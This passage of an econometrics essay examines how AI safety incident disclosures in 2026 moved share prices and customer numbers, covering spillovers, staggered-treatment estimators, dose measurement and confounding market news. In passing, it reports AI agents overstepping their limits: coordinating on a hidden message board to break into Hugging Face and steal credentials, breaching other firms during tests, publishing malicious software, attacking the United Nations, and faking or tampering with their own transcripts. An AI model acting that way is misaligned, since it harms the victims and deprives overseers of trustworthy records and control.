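Share price moves on Monday, September 14, 2026 are some evidence of how widely safety news can affect firms. The weekend before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development, citing safety, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had agreed. On Monday, AI shares fell around the world. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI models, closed down 3.4%, SpaceX 2% and SoftBank 10.7%. South Korea's main index, which two chipmakers dominate, lost 3.3%. The S&P 500 fell by only 0.5%, and more of its shares rose than fell.

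AI-related shares moved in different directions on the news. That morning Intel, AMD and the chip designer Marvell were down between 5% and 6%, while Alphabet was up by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by 1.4%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. One analyst thought this was because chipmakers depend on data centre construction, whereas the companies that pay for the data centres could stop building and keep the profits from what they already had. Another expected Meta and other developers to use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Software companies whose products AI might replace did best, with Autodesk up 7.8%, Intuit 5.5% and Adobe 5.3% by the close.

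If a listed developer's shares had fallen by 4% that day, its loss would have been 0.6% relative to Nvidia, 3.5% relative to the S&P 500, 9.3% relative to Adobe and 11.8% relative to Autodesk. The news affected all four. Adobe and Autodesk, which were in a different industry from the developer, were the worst comparisons.

Other news makes the cause less certain. Oil prices and bond yields rose that day, and traders saw an 88% chance of a US interest rate increase that Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027, which was bad news for SoftBank regardless of AI safety. But the prospect of slower AI development explains better than oil prices or interest rates why chipmakers fell while software companies soared.

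However, the September 14 news was not an incident but a call from the heads of the leading laboratories for a change of policy on how fast the whole industry should grow. An incident at one company would affect the sector in this way only if investors thought it made a slowdown or strict new rules more likely. September 14 therefore shows that such expectations can move the whole sector, but it is little evidence of how strongly a typical incident would do so. US shares fell again two weeks later, on a day with news of an actual incident in which a rogue OpenAI model attacked the United Nations, but the title of Dittman (2026), *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, gives the war in the Middle East as much weight as AI.

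### Comparison firms that disclose later

A firm that is untreated in July may be treated by September, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed incidents within a few months of each other. This matters a great deal for customer data, which researchers usually follow over months, but little for a two-day window, because Anthropic had not yet disclosed anything on July 21 or 22.

Suppose developer A discloses in July and loses 2% of its customers a month for the rest of the year. Developer B discloses in September and loses 3% that month. Using A as the comparison firm for B gives an estimated effect of −3% − (−2%) = −1%, because the calculation treats the continuing damage from A's disclosure as normal business. A researcher can make this comparison without noticing, because the usual regression, with an intercept for each firm and each period, averages many two-firm comparisons.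 Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) that some of these use firms treated earlier as controls for firms treated later. If the effects grow over time, such comparisons can bias the average badly and even give it the wrong sign.

Newer methods called staggered-treatment estimators avoid this. The version by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, also from 2021, estimates the effect separately for each group of firms with the same treatment date. It compares each group only with firms that have not yet been treated or never are, then averages the results. If developer C has disclosed nothing by September and its customer numbers are steady, the estimate for B is the correct −3%.

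These estimators use better comparisons, but they still assume that one firm's disclosure has no effect on another. If C loses 1% of its customers in September because people now distrust all AI developers, the estimate for B is −2%, which understates the effect by one percentage point, and reweighting the same three firms cannot correct it. The estimators also require firms whose outcomes have not moved in anticipation of their own disclosure, so a developer that investors already suspect is not a valid control even if it has published nothing. Each disclosure also leaves fewer firms to use as controls. By the end of September, the three best-known American laboratories had all disclosed incidents, so few large developers would have been left as controls for a disclosure in October.

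It is also hard to call any developer "never treated", because a researcher knows only which developers have disclosed an incident. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incident, may not have looked for one, or may be about to announce one.

### Estimating the spillover directly

One remedy is to include the spillover in the regression. Berg and colleagues sort firms into groups, such as industries or regions, and write

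y = β₀ + β₁d + βₜpd + β꜀p(1 − d) + e

Here d is 1 for a treated firm and 0 for an untreated one, and p is the fraction of firms in the group that are treated. β₁ is the direct effect. The spillovers are βₜp on treated firms and β꜀p on untreated firms, so if a tenth of the group is treated, the spillover on an untreated firm is a tenth of β꜀.

They use coffee shops to show the danger of leaving out the last two effects. A rise in the price of beans lowers sales by 4 at each shop it affects. But customers of the more expensive shops look elsewhere, which raises sales at every shop in a city by 3.6 times the share of the city's shops that are affected. That share is 90% in half of the cities and 10% in the other half. Affected shops are mostly in the cities with the higher share, so they get more of the benefit. Average sales are 8.95 at affected shops and 10.65 at the others. Comparing these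 averages gives an effect of −1.7, less than half of the true −4, even though the affected shops were chosen at random.

Their real example is Commerzbank, a German bank that cut its lending during the 2008 financial crisis. Kilian Huber had earlier found that firms fully dependent on the bank reduced employment by 2 to 3 percentage points more than other firms. Berg and colleagues obtained a similar figure with Huber's method, but the direct effect rose to 5.5 points when they allowed the spillover to differ between the two kinds of firm. They explain that job cuts at Commerzbank's customers reduced spending in the area, which hurt the comparison firms. Weaker demand made little further difference to the firms that had lost their credit, because they were already shrinking for lack of money. The original comparison therefore subtracted a loss that only the comparison firms suffered, which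 made the direct effect look smaller.

For AI developers the main obstacle is that p hardly varies. Huber's data covered many German counties, some with far more Commerzbank customers than others. AI developers form more or less one group, so on any given day p is the same for all of them, and the regression cannot distinguish a spillover from other news that moved the whole sector. A researcher might split the market into coding tools, general chatbots and image generators, or into countries, and look for incidents that concern only some of them. But the method also requires that spillovers stay within each group, which is doubtful in AI. Johannesson and colleagues note that shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic released a legal plug-in for Claude in early February 2026.

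Researchers often make this problem worse by giving each industry its own intercept for each date, which removes anything that affects the whole industry on that day. The regression then compares a developer only with other developers, which are the firms most exposed to spillover. Adding companies from other industries doesn't help, because the intercepts stop the regression from using them as controls. Berg and colleagues show that these intercepts remove the bias when spillovers are equal for treated and untreated firms, but can increase it when spillovers differ.

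### Bounds

A researcher who cannot estimate the spillover may still be able to put bounds on it. Rearranging the earlier formula gives D = estimate + S. If the estimate is −4% and the researcher assumes the spillover on rivals was between −3% and +2%, the direct effect was between −7% and −2%. This range is wide but excludes zero, and readers who disagree about the spillover can substitute their own bounds.

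It is tempting to narrow the range by measuring S, for instance by comparing the rivals with food producers on the same day. If the rivals lost 2% relative to food producers, adding this to the estimate gives −4% + (−2%) = −6%. But the rivals cancel out of the calculation:

(developer − rivals) + (rivals − food producers) = developer − food producers

The corrected estimate is just a comparison of the developer with food producers, so it is only as good as that comparison. Measuring the spillover on rivals is useful in itself, as the Volkswagen study shows, but researchers still have to find unaffected firms.

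*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, 2023) addresses a different weakness. Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the two groups moved together before the event. Rambachan and Roth use the earlier differences between the groups to limit how far they could have drifted apart afterwards for other reasons. Suppose that before the disclosure, the gap between a developer's customer growth and that of its comparison firms changed by at most 1.5 points from one month to the next, and that the estimated effect in the first month after the disclosure is −4%. If the later drift was no larger than the largest earlier one, the effect was between −5.5% and −2.5%, leaving sampling error aside. If the drift could have been twice as large, the range is −7% to −1%. The range includes zero once the allowed drift reaches about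 2.7 times the earlier maximum (4 ÷ 1.5), and a careful study would report that number.

The permitted drift accumulates, and by the third month it could reach 4.5 points even under the stricter limit, so an effect of −4% in that month would no longer be distinguishable from zero. AI developers' growth rates differ widely and change quickly, so the earlier differences would often be large, which would make the ranges wide.

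This approach handles drift much better than spillover. A spillover begins on the day of the disclosure, so data from earlier months can't show how large it will be. Two developers' sales could pass every check for parallel trends over three years, and then both developers could lose customers because of one developer's incident. A researcher can widen the limit to allow for spillover, but has to decide how much by judgement or from evidence in other industries.

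### Close rivals or distant firms

A developer's disclosure is most likely to affect the firms most similar to that developer. Berg and Streitz, in *Handling Spillover Effects in Empirical Research*, describe this as a trade-off between spillovers and endogeneity. Endogeneity here means that treated and untreated firms differ in ways that would have affected the outcome even without the disclosure.

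The best choice of untreated firms depends on what else happens on the day of the disclosure. In an invented example, a disclosure lowers a developer's shares by 6%, rival developers' by 2% and cloud companies' by 0.5%. It raises business software shares by 0.5%, because slower adoption of AI would help those companies, and has no effect on food producers. On the quiet day nothing else happens, but on the busy day unrelated news about chips also lowers the shares of all developers by 3 percentage points, cloud companies by 2 and software companies by 0.5.

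| Comparison firms | Estimate on the quiet day | Estimate on the busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | −4.0% | −4.0% |
| Cloud companies | −5.5% | −6.5% |
| Business software companies | −6.5% | −9.0% |
| Food producers | −6.0% | −9.0% |

The true effect is −6% on both days. Using food producers as the untreated firms produces exactly that estimate on the quiet day but an error of 3 points on the busy one. With rival developers, the error is 2 points on both days, because they share the chip news with the treated firm and the disclosure also lowers their share prices. With cloud companies, the estimate is within half a point on both days, which suggests choosing firms that are only moderately similar to the treated firm. But the numbers in this example were chosen in advance, and a researcher with real data sees only the estimates, not their errors.

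A sensible study would therefore group the untreated firms by their exposure to the developer's news and report an estimate for each group. If all the groups give about −6%, neither spillover nor mismatch is likely to be large, since the two errors would have to offset each other in every group. If the estimate grows steadily from close rivals to distant firms, as on the busy day, contagion may have pulled the rivals down, or AI shares may have been falling for another reason. Both would produce the same pattern, so the researcher has to find out what other news came out that day.

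## Measuring how strongly each firm was treated

Dividing firms into treated and untreated also hides how much disclosures differ. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test and then stopped (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). A yes-or-no variable is 1 in both cases. Treatment intensity, which researchers often call the dose, measures this difference.

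A graded measure can also strengthen the case that the disclosure caused the loss. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) cites Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 argument about smoking. Deaths from lung cancer rose with the number of cigarettes people smoked each day, which is hard to explain if smoking is harmless.

### What the number should capture

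A firm's loss depends on at least five things:

- how severe the incident was
- how much it surprised investors
- whether they blame the developer or someone else
- how much of the firm's value comes from the affected product
- whether a regulator can punish the firm or restrict its sales

Some of these factors multiply each other. Suppose an incident cuts the value of any affected product by 10%. The product makes up 80% of developer A's value, and investors did not expect an incident at all, so A loses 8%. The product makes up only 5% of developer B's value, and investors already thought an incident was 60% likely, so B loses 10% × 5% × 40% = 0.2%. A study that recorded only whether each firm was affected would estimate an average loss of 4.1%, which is wrong for both. An index that adds up points for each factor would also mislead, because B would get full points for severity even though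 little of its value depends on the product.

Fault is probably the hardest of the five to grade. OpenAI's technical report says that on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, which looks bad for the company. In the Anthropic and Google cases, much of the blame could fall on Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests and had left internet access open by mistake. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to be one issue, so a researcher could count them as one failure or four.

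### Three companies on eight scales

The first two columns below cover the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents, except in the last row, which comes from a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute.

| Scale | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations broken into | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Organisations affected in any way | 5 or more | 3 to 17 | 3 |
| Agents or runs involved | About 700 | 6 | 3 cases, number of runs not given |
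| What the agents obtained | Credentials, private data, four code repositories | Credentials, access to several hundred database rows | Reportedly nothing |
| Who found it | The victim | The developer | Apparently the testing company |
| Time from finding it to publication | 1 day | 6 days | About 7 weeks |
| Dates with major new facts | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Unauthorised actions in the UK test | 2 | 17 | None reported |

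Each company ranks worst on at least one measure. OpenAI's case involved the most agents, and they took the most. Anthropic's case may have affected the most organisations, and its model accounted for most of the actions in the UK test. Google was the slowest to publish.

The number of affected organisations depends on what counts as affected. OpenAI's agents exploited Hugging Face and an application that a customer had put on Modal, a cloud service, but they also used accounts on other services. Anthropic says that one of its models published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of these systems belonged to a security company already among the three victims. If the other 14 all had different owners, the total would be 17.

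OpenAI ranks worse than Anthropic by both number and rate. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the hidden message board but only about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at least 0.7% took part, compared with 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed (6 out of 141,006).

As for harm, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. Gemini retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

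The UK test reverses the ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, its model was involved in two of the 19 events that the institute identified, and another laboratory's models were involved in the rest. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) names the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The test is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison, but event counts alone don't give rates of misbehavior. If the institute ran Mythos 5 eight or nine times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models misbehaved at about the same rate.

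Dates with major new facts are only a rough guide to press volume. They show why the OpenAI story stayed in the news longer, but not how many articles followed each one.

Some of the differences also reflect how closely outsiders examined each company. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning its own outside review, so its figures came from the company alone. The OpenAI figures are limited too, because the review did not cover the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers also wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting such reviews and that this influenced their drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

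### Choosing a scale and a date

After choosing what to count, a researcher still has to decide how to enter it in a regression. Suppose all three companies had listed shares and the dose was the number of agents, at 700, 6 and 3. The regression slope would be almost exactly OpenAI's return minus the average of the other two, divided by about 700, so the graded measure would in effect be a yes-or-no variable for OpenAI. Taking base-10 logarithms gives doses of 2.8, 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the difference between Anthropic and Google count for more, but nothing in the data shows which version is right.

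The dose also has to match what investors knew during the event window. The figure of 700 agents became public on August 26, so a study of July 21 and 22 can't use it. Nuclear accidents pose the same problem. Japan's regulator first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 on the seven-level international scale, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. A study that used the final rating to explain first-day share prices would rely on information nobody had at the time.

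### Incident databases

A study of many incidents would need scores from a source that covers them all. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of submitted reports, invites people to submit an event whenever they are in doubt. This helps it catch unusual cases but makes an entry weak evidence that anything serious happened. Its lead editor is credited with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous contributors combined and 93 for the next named person. Relying so much on one person may keep the entries consistent, but that person's reading habits and judgement affect which developers appear most often.

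The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,489 entries, because software collects them from news articles and AI writes the labels. The OECD describes it as a monitor of media discourse, and a count of its entries is a poor measure of safety. For example, it lists public opposition to a planned data centre in Nova Scotia as a hazard under Anthropic's name. A developer can also add to its own count by publishing safety work. OECD's *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Control Roadmap* (2026) classifies a plan for controlling rogue agents as a hazard, although nobody had reported any harm.

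One entry covers a US ban on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in federal agencies. Its summary treats an earlier Wall Street sell-off as economic harm caused by DeepSeek's models. A researcher who used that harm to explain share prices would be using a fall in prices to explain the same fall. The AI-written reason for the entry's label also contradicts the summary, since it gives no sign that any harm has occurred.

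Combined databases still depend on the press. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from three collections, represented each by one media article, and used a language model to classify the reported responses in 6,893 of them. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the collection, had at least one response from the four categories the researchers added, which include legal action and denial. A variable marking any such response would therefore equal 1 for about four in five incidents and would hardly separate mild cases from serious ones.

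### Scores from people and language models

Expert scales look more precise than they are. Security specialists use a scale called CVSS to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 people to rate the same flaws again. Of these, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. CVSS has detailed written rules, so ratings of AI incidents, which have no settled scale, could easily be less consistent.

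A language model can score thousands of disclosures cheaply, and a researcher can restrict it to the text that investors had on the day. However, the score may depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Wijk and colleagues used AI to count the agents that showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, they got at least 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under looser ones. Their search for agents that had faked parts of a transcript also missed one they knew about. If the model was trained after the event, its training data may include what happened next, and its score for a July statement may reflect facts that emerged in August. And if the text comes from the developer, the score will partly measure how well the developer writes about its own failures.

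### Random error flattens the slope

Suppose x is the true dose and the researcher observes x + u, where u is a random error unrelated to the dose or to anything else that moves the return. In a large sample, the regression then gives

estimated slope = true slope × var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(u))

If the measurement error varies as much as the true dose, the estimated slope is half the true one. An extra step of severity that costs a firm 2% of its value appears to cost 1%. The estimate shrinks further when the incidents are similar in severity. With an error variance of 1, the estimated slope is 80% of the true one in a sample of very different incidents with var(x) = 4, but only a third of it in a sample with var(x) = 0.5. The incidents that share Irregular's testing fault may vary about as little as the second sample.

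Averaging two people's scores for each incident halves the error variance if their mistakes are independent. When the errors in one rater's scores vary as much as the true scores, the estimate then keeps two thirds of the slope instead of half. If both raters are equally accurate, the correlation between their scores also estimates the fraction of the slope that one rater's scores preserve. If the correlation is 0.5, the researcher can correct the slope from one rater's scores by dividing it by 0.5. But two raters who read the same misleading press release will make the same mistake, and two runs of one language model are even less independent. Shared mistakes make the scores agree too well, so the correction is too small.

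### When the error isn't random

An estimate based on a noisy measure is not a safe lower limit when the measurement error is related to the firm or its share price. Researchers sometimes treat it as one, reasoning that random error can only shrink the estimate.

Firms that search more thoroughly find more incidents. Suppose developers A and B each run 140,000 tests, and agents escape in 6 of A's and 12 of B's. A searches all its records and reports 6 escapes, while B searches a tenth of its records and finds about 1. A's score is then about six times B's, although B had twice as many escapes. If customers also trust A more because it is careful, A will lose few of them, and the study may find that worse incidents do less damage.

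A firm's dose can depend heavily on its decision to publish, as the Google case shows. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge, Google had not disclosed the incident because it did not consider it an example of misalignment. Google's dose might still be zero if *The Wall Street Journal* hadn't approached the company.

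Press coverage has the opposite problem, because a large fall in the share price is itself news. Suppose investors do not care about severity at all, so the true slope is zero. Abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3 points, and every 5-point fall adds one unit to a coverage score whose variance is 2. The estimated slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the score:

(−0.2 × 3²) ÷ 2 = −0.9

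The study would report that each unit of coverage lowers a firm's value by 0.9%, when the falls in value caused the coverage. Counting only articles published before trading began would avoid this error, but only for news that breaks while the market is closed. Scoring the text of the first public statement is usually safer.

### Why comparing doses needs a stronger assumption

Measuring the dose perfectly doesn't make firms comparable. Callaway and colleagues distinguish the effect of receiving a given dose instead of none from the effect of receiving a slightly larger dose. The ordinary parallel trends assumption is enough to estimate the first, because the researcher can compare the firms at each dose with untreated firms. Estimating the second requires comparing treated firms with each other, and they may respond differently to the same dose.

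Suppose developer A has a mild incident, with a dose of 1, and loses 2% of its customers relative to untreated firms. Developer B has a severe incident, with a dose of 2, and loses 8%. It is tempting to conclude that the extra unit of severity cost 6 points. But B sells mostly to banks, and even a mild incident would have cost it 5% of its customers. The gap then splits into two parts:

−8 − (−2) = [−8 − (−5)] + [−5 − (−2)] = −3 + (−3)

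Only the first −3 is an effect of severity. The second is selection bias, Callaway and colleagues' term for the difference between how A and B would have responded to the same mild incident. The researcher can't calculate it because B never had a mild incident, so the 5% response it would have had can't be observed.

To interpret the gap as an effect of the dose, a researcher needs what they call strong parallel trends. For every dose d,

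E[Y₂(d) − Y₁(0)] = E[Y₂(d) − Y₁(0) | dose = d]

The assumption is that firms that received a given dose changed by as much as all firms would have changed, on average, if they had received that dose. Checking that the firms moved together before the disclosure cannot test this, because every firm's dose was zero then.

The assumption is doubtful for AI developers because the dose partly reflects what kind of company each one is. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model trained to persist and to work with other agents. A developer that trains such models may also have different customers and faster growth. Callaway and colleagues also discuss a weaker assumption, that firms with similar doses would have responded alike. Anthropic and Google each had three victims in tests run by the same company, so under this assumption comparing them with each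 other is easier to defend than comparing either with OpenAI. The comparison would have to use customer data, since Anthropic was not yet listed, and allow for the seven weeks between the two firms' disclosures.

A single regression slope can also hide which doses cause the losses. Take five firms with doses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and suppose investors react only to the worst incident, which lowers its developer's share price by 10%. The regression gives a slope of −2 points per unit of dose, which implies that each step up in dose causes a 2-point loss. The true loss is zero for each step up to a dose of 3, and 10 points for the step from 3 to 4. In general, the regression gives most weight to changes near the average dose. With enough firms, a researcher can instead report a separate effect for each range of doses.

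### When every firm is treated

If a disclosure makes investors suspect every developer, no developer has a dose of zero. Labour economists faced this problem when the US federal minimum wage rose, since the new law applied in every state. David Card's 1992 study, which Callaway and colleagues use as an example, defined each state's dose as the share of teenagers who had earned less than the new minimum. Card could measure this share before the change, and it was higher in low-wage states, where the increase affected more workers.

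A researcher could do the same with AI by measuring how much each listed company depended on AI agents before July 2026. The sample would then include hundreds of software companies, cloud providers and business customers instead of a handful of developers. Because the dose would be fixed in advance, neither the incident's press coverage nor the fall in prices could affect it. But the study would measure how losses spread among companies that depend on agents, not the developer's own loss from the disclosure. The share prices of companies with similar exposure also often move together on ordinary days.

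Without untreated firms, comparing doses can at best show how much value a firm loses per additional unit of dose. Suppose a disclosure lowers every developer's value by 3%, plus 1% for each unit of dose. Developers with doses of 1, 2 and 4 lose 4%, 5% and 7%. If strong parallel trends holds, a regression of returns on dose correctly estimates a loss of 1% per unit, with an intercept of −3%. But the data would look the same if the disclosure had lowered values by only 1% per unit and bad news about chips had lowered all AI shares by 3% that day.

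## Separating the disclosure from other news

Other news can also move a firm's share price on the day of a disclosure. Averaging over many disclosures by different firms on unrelated dates reduces the resulting error, because the good and bad surprises mostly cancel. If other news typically moves a share by 2 percentage points, up or down, the typical error is 2 points for a single disclosure but 2 ÷ √600, or about 0.08 points, for the average of 600.

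Adding firms without adding dates doesn't separate the disclosure from other news that affects all the firms that day. Suppose a researcher studies how 300 software companies reacted to a single disclosure. Each company's own news moves its stock by about 2 points, up or down, and a report on interest rates moves all 300 stocks by 1.5 points the same day. The company-specific moves average out to about 0.1 points, but the 1.5 points remain however many companies the study includes.

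The researcher could instead compare the companies with each other, for example by testing whether those that depended most on AI agents lost the most. News that moves every company's share price equally does not affect this comparison. But other news very often hits the most dependent companies hardest too.

### Significant results on ordinary days

*Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) begins with three events from 2019: a tentative trade deal between the US and China, a British parliamentary vote against leaving the EU without a deal, and a lunar eclipse, which many cultures consider a bad omen. Companies that invested heavily did better than others after the trade deal and the vote, and worse after the eclipse. All three results were statistically significant at the 5% level. But the relationship between investment and returns was significant on 49% of trading days that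 year, and on more than 40% of days it was stronger than after any of the three events.

Their model explains why. Let x be a characteristic of each firm, such as its dependence on AI agents. On the day of the event, a firm's return is

r = m + (n + e)(x − x̄) + δ

Here m is the average return of all firms that day, x̄ is the average of x, and δ is the firm's own noise. The researcher wants to know e, the extra return per unit of x that the event causes. The day's other news, which Cohn and colleagues call routine news, has an effect of the same kind, n. It averages zero over many days but is rarely zero on any one of them. A regression of that day's returns on x estimates n + e, and the day's returns alone cannot separate the two. The error in the estimate of e therefore has two parts:

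variance of the error = sampling variance + variance of n

Adding more firms reduces the sampling variance but not the variance of n. The usual standard error covers only the sampling variance, so it overstates the estimate's precision.

To see how much this matters, Cohn and colleagues ran the regression on each of the 7,811 trading days from 1991 to 2021. They used 11,549 US companies outside finance and utilities and eight characteristics, including size, cash holdings and debt. One was whether the company had its headquarters in New York, which came from the Geithner study. If other news did not matter, about 1% of days would be significant at the 1% level and 5% at the 5% level. The averages across the eight characteristics were far higher:

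| Method | Significant at 1% | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard errors | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Standard errors clustered by industry | 17.7% | 29.2% |
| Clustered, with an intercept for each industry | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Ordinary standard errors, five-day returns | 38.7% | 49.2% |

For size, cash holdings and the ratio of market value to book value, the false-positive rate with ordinary standard errors was nearly 50% even at the 1% significance level. For the false-positive rate to be 5% at the 5% level, the average standard error would have to be 3.4 times as large.

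Clustering by industry accounts for the tendency of companies in the same industry to rise and fall together. It helps, but false-positive rates for some characteristics still reached 34% at the 1% level, because many of the groups that move together are not industries. Cohn and colleagues found that 49 industry categories explained only about as much of the variation in returns across companies as the single strongest statistical factor. The important groups also changed over time. Exposure to the financial crisis mattered in 2008, and exposure to "meme stocks" such as GameStop, which small investors had made popular online, mattered in 2021. AI has produced its own groups, such as the chipmakers and their customers, whose shares moved in opposite directions on September 14, 2026, although the label "technology" would have put them together.

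Cohn and colleagues recommend judging the event day against ordinary days. The researcher runs the same regression on the event day and on each of the 199 trading days before it, then ranks the 200 slopes by their distance from the average. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the event day is among the ten or so most extreme. None of the three events from 2019 is significant by this test, even at the 10% level. Cohn and colleagues found that only 13% of comparable papers in three leading finance journals over ten years had used a test of this type.

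The test can miss real effects. Cohn and colleagues added an artificial effect to returns on ordinary days, equal to 0.25 percentage points per standard deviation of the characteristic, and counted how often the test detected it. The test detected the effect 39% of the time with one-day returns and only 13% of the time with five-day returns. A version that gives less weight to companies whose shares usually move together raised these rates to 72% and 27%.

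The test also assumes that the other news on the event day is like the news on the 199 days before. If the event falls in an unusually turbulent week, the test will still produce too many false positives.

### Anthropic's first two days of trading

Markets were unusually turbulent on November 19 and 20, 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026) reported that investors were also reacting that day to US Federal Reserve minutes in which nearly all officials saw a need for higher interest rates. The chipmaker AMD was down 9.2% that afternoon because an investment fund had bet against it. Oil prices rose after attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to AsiaOne's *Stocks fall as Anthropic debut fails to ease AI concerns; dollar rises* (2026).

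The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks raised its revenue forecast, which lifted its shares by 5.6% and those of its competitors by 3 to 5%. If an AI developer had disclosed a break-in by one of its agents that day, a researcher might have attributed those gains to investors expecting companies to spend more on protection.

After the close, Anthropic's shares fell by more than 5% on news that Apple planned an AI agent (The Straits Times, *Asian stocks fall, Anthropic slips in after-hours*, 2026). By 7:25 the next morning they were down more than 10%, and Asian markets had already dropped sharply. During the day, Reuters reported that the US securities regulator was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Nvidia closed down 14%, the Nasdaq 5.3%, the S&P 500 3.7%, and Anthropic 8.5%, at $88.91 (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). Other reports put Anthropic's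 close at $88.30. Slashdot reported a fall of nearly 2% in the S&P 500, probably from earlier in the session.

Journalists also attributed the sell-off to older news. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left abruptly after a scandal, and the midterm elections of November 3 had made it harder to win approval for new data centres. Both were public before November 20, so prices would already have reflected them if markets absorb news at once. They may still have made investors quicker to sell when the accounting report came out, but journalists' explanations for a sell-off can include news that investors already knew.

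The underwriters' extra shares are easier to rule out as a cause. By Dina's figures, the underwriters' option on 147 million shares raised about $12 billion. Selling those shares at $83 instead of the closing price of $97.17 cost existing shareholders about $2.1 billion. That is 16 cents for each of the 13.4 billion shares, or 0.16% of the price. Even if nobody had expected the sale, it would explain almost none of the 8.5% fall.

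Now suppose Anthropic had also published an incident report before the market opened on November 20. These three explanations, with invented figures for everything except the total and the market's fall, would fit the closing price equally well:

| | Disclosure lowered the price | Disclosure had no effect | Disclosure raised the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | −3.7% | −7.4% | −7.4% |
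| Apple's plans and other news | −1.8% | −1.1% | −3.0% |
| Safety disclosure | −3.0% | 0% | +1.9% |
| Total | −8.5% | −8.5% | −8.5% |

The first explanation assumes that Anthropic's stock moves one for one with the S&P 500, and the other two assume that it moves twice as much. One previous day of trading was not enough to tell which assumption was right. Earlier trading could not be used to estimate what Apple's plans were worth either, because investors had only just heard of them.

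### The news around the July disclosures

The disclosures of July 2026 came during the weeks when the largest technology companies reported their results:

| Date | AI safety news | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face | Chip shares rally; fighting in the Middle East; tariff disputes |
| July 22 | First full session after OpenAI's statement | Software shares weak; oil at a six-week high; Alphabet and Tesla report after the close |
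| July 23 | No new disclosure | Technology shares fall; ten-year bond yield at a 52-week high |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI widens the scope of its case; Hugging Face publishes a long report | The Federal Reserve leaves interest rates unchanged |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents | Microsoft has its best day in nearly 18 years |
| July 31 | First full session after Anthropic's disclosure | Amazon rises and Apple falls after their results; record rise in Seoul |

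Microsoft, which owned up to 27% of OpenAI, fell 1.78% on July 22. The stake was worth less than 8% of Microsoft's assumed market value, so OpenAI would have had to lose about 23% of its value for the Hugging Face attack to explain the fall. Trading Economics' *US Stocks Close Lower Ahead of Big Tech Earnings* (2026) shows larger falls that day at IBM (2.15%) and Salesforce (4.02%), and Reuters' *Wall Street indexes dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus* (2026) describes software companies as weak in general. That weakness also makes it harder to attribute all of JFrog's 7.95% fall that day to the analyst who linked it to the attack.

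Chip shares rose 5.2% on July 21, according to Reuters' *Wall St ends higher on chip stocks recovery; earnings in focus* (2026). OpenAI's statement came too late in the day to explain much of that rise, so an event window covering all of July 21 mostly measures reactions to other news.

Extending the window by one day, to July 23, would include a 7% fall at Alphabet and a fall of almost 15% at Tesla, both after the companies reported earnings (The Motley Fool, *Stock Market Today, July 23*, 2026). Alphabet had beaten forecasts, but its spending on AI had made its free cash flow negative (Kataria, *Alphabet postQ*, 2026). If Alphabet were the comparison firm, a developer whose shares fell 3% on July 23 would appear to have gained 4%.

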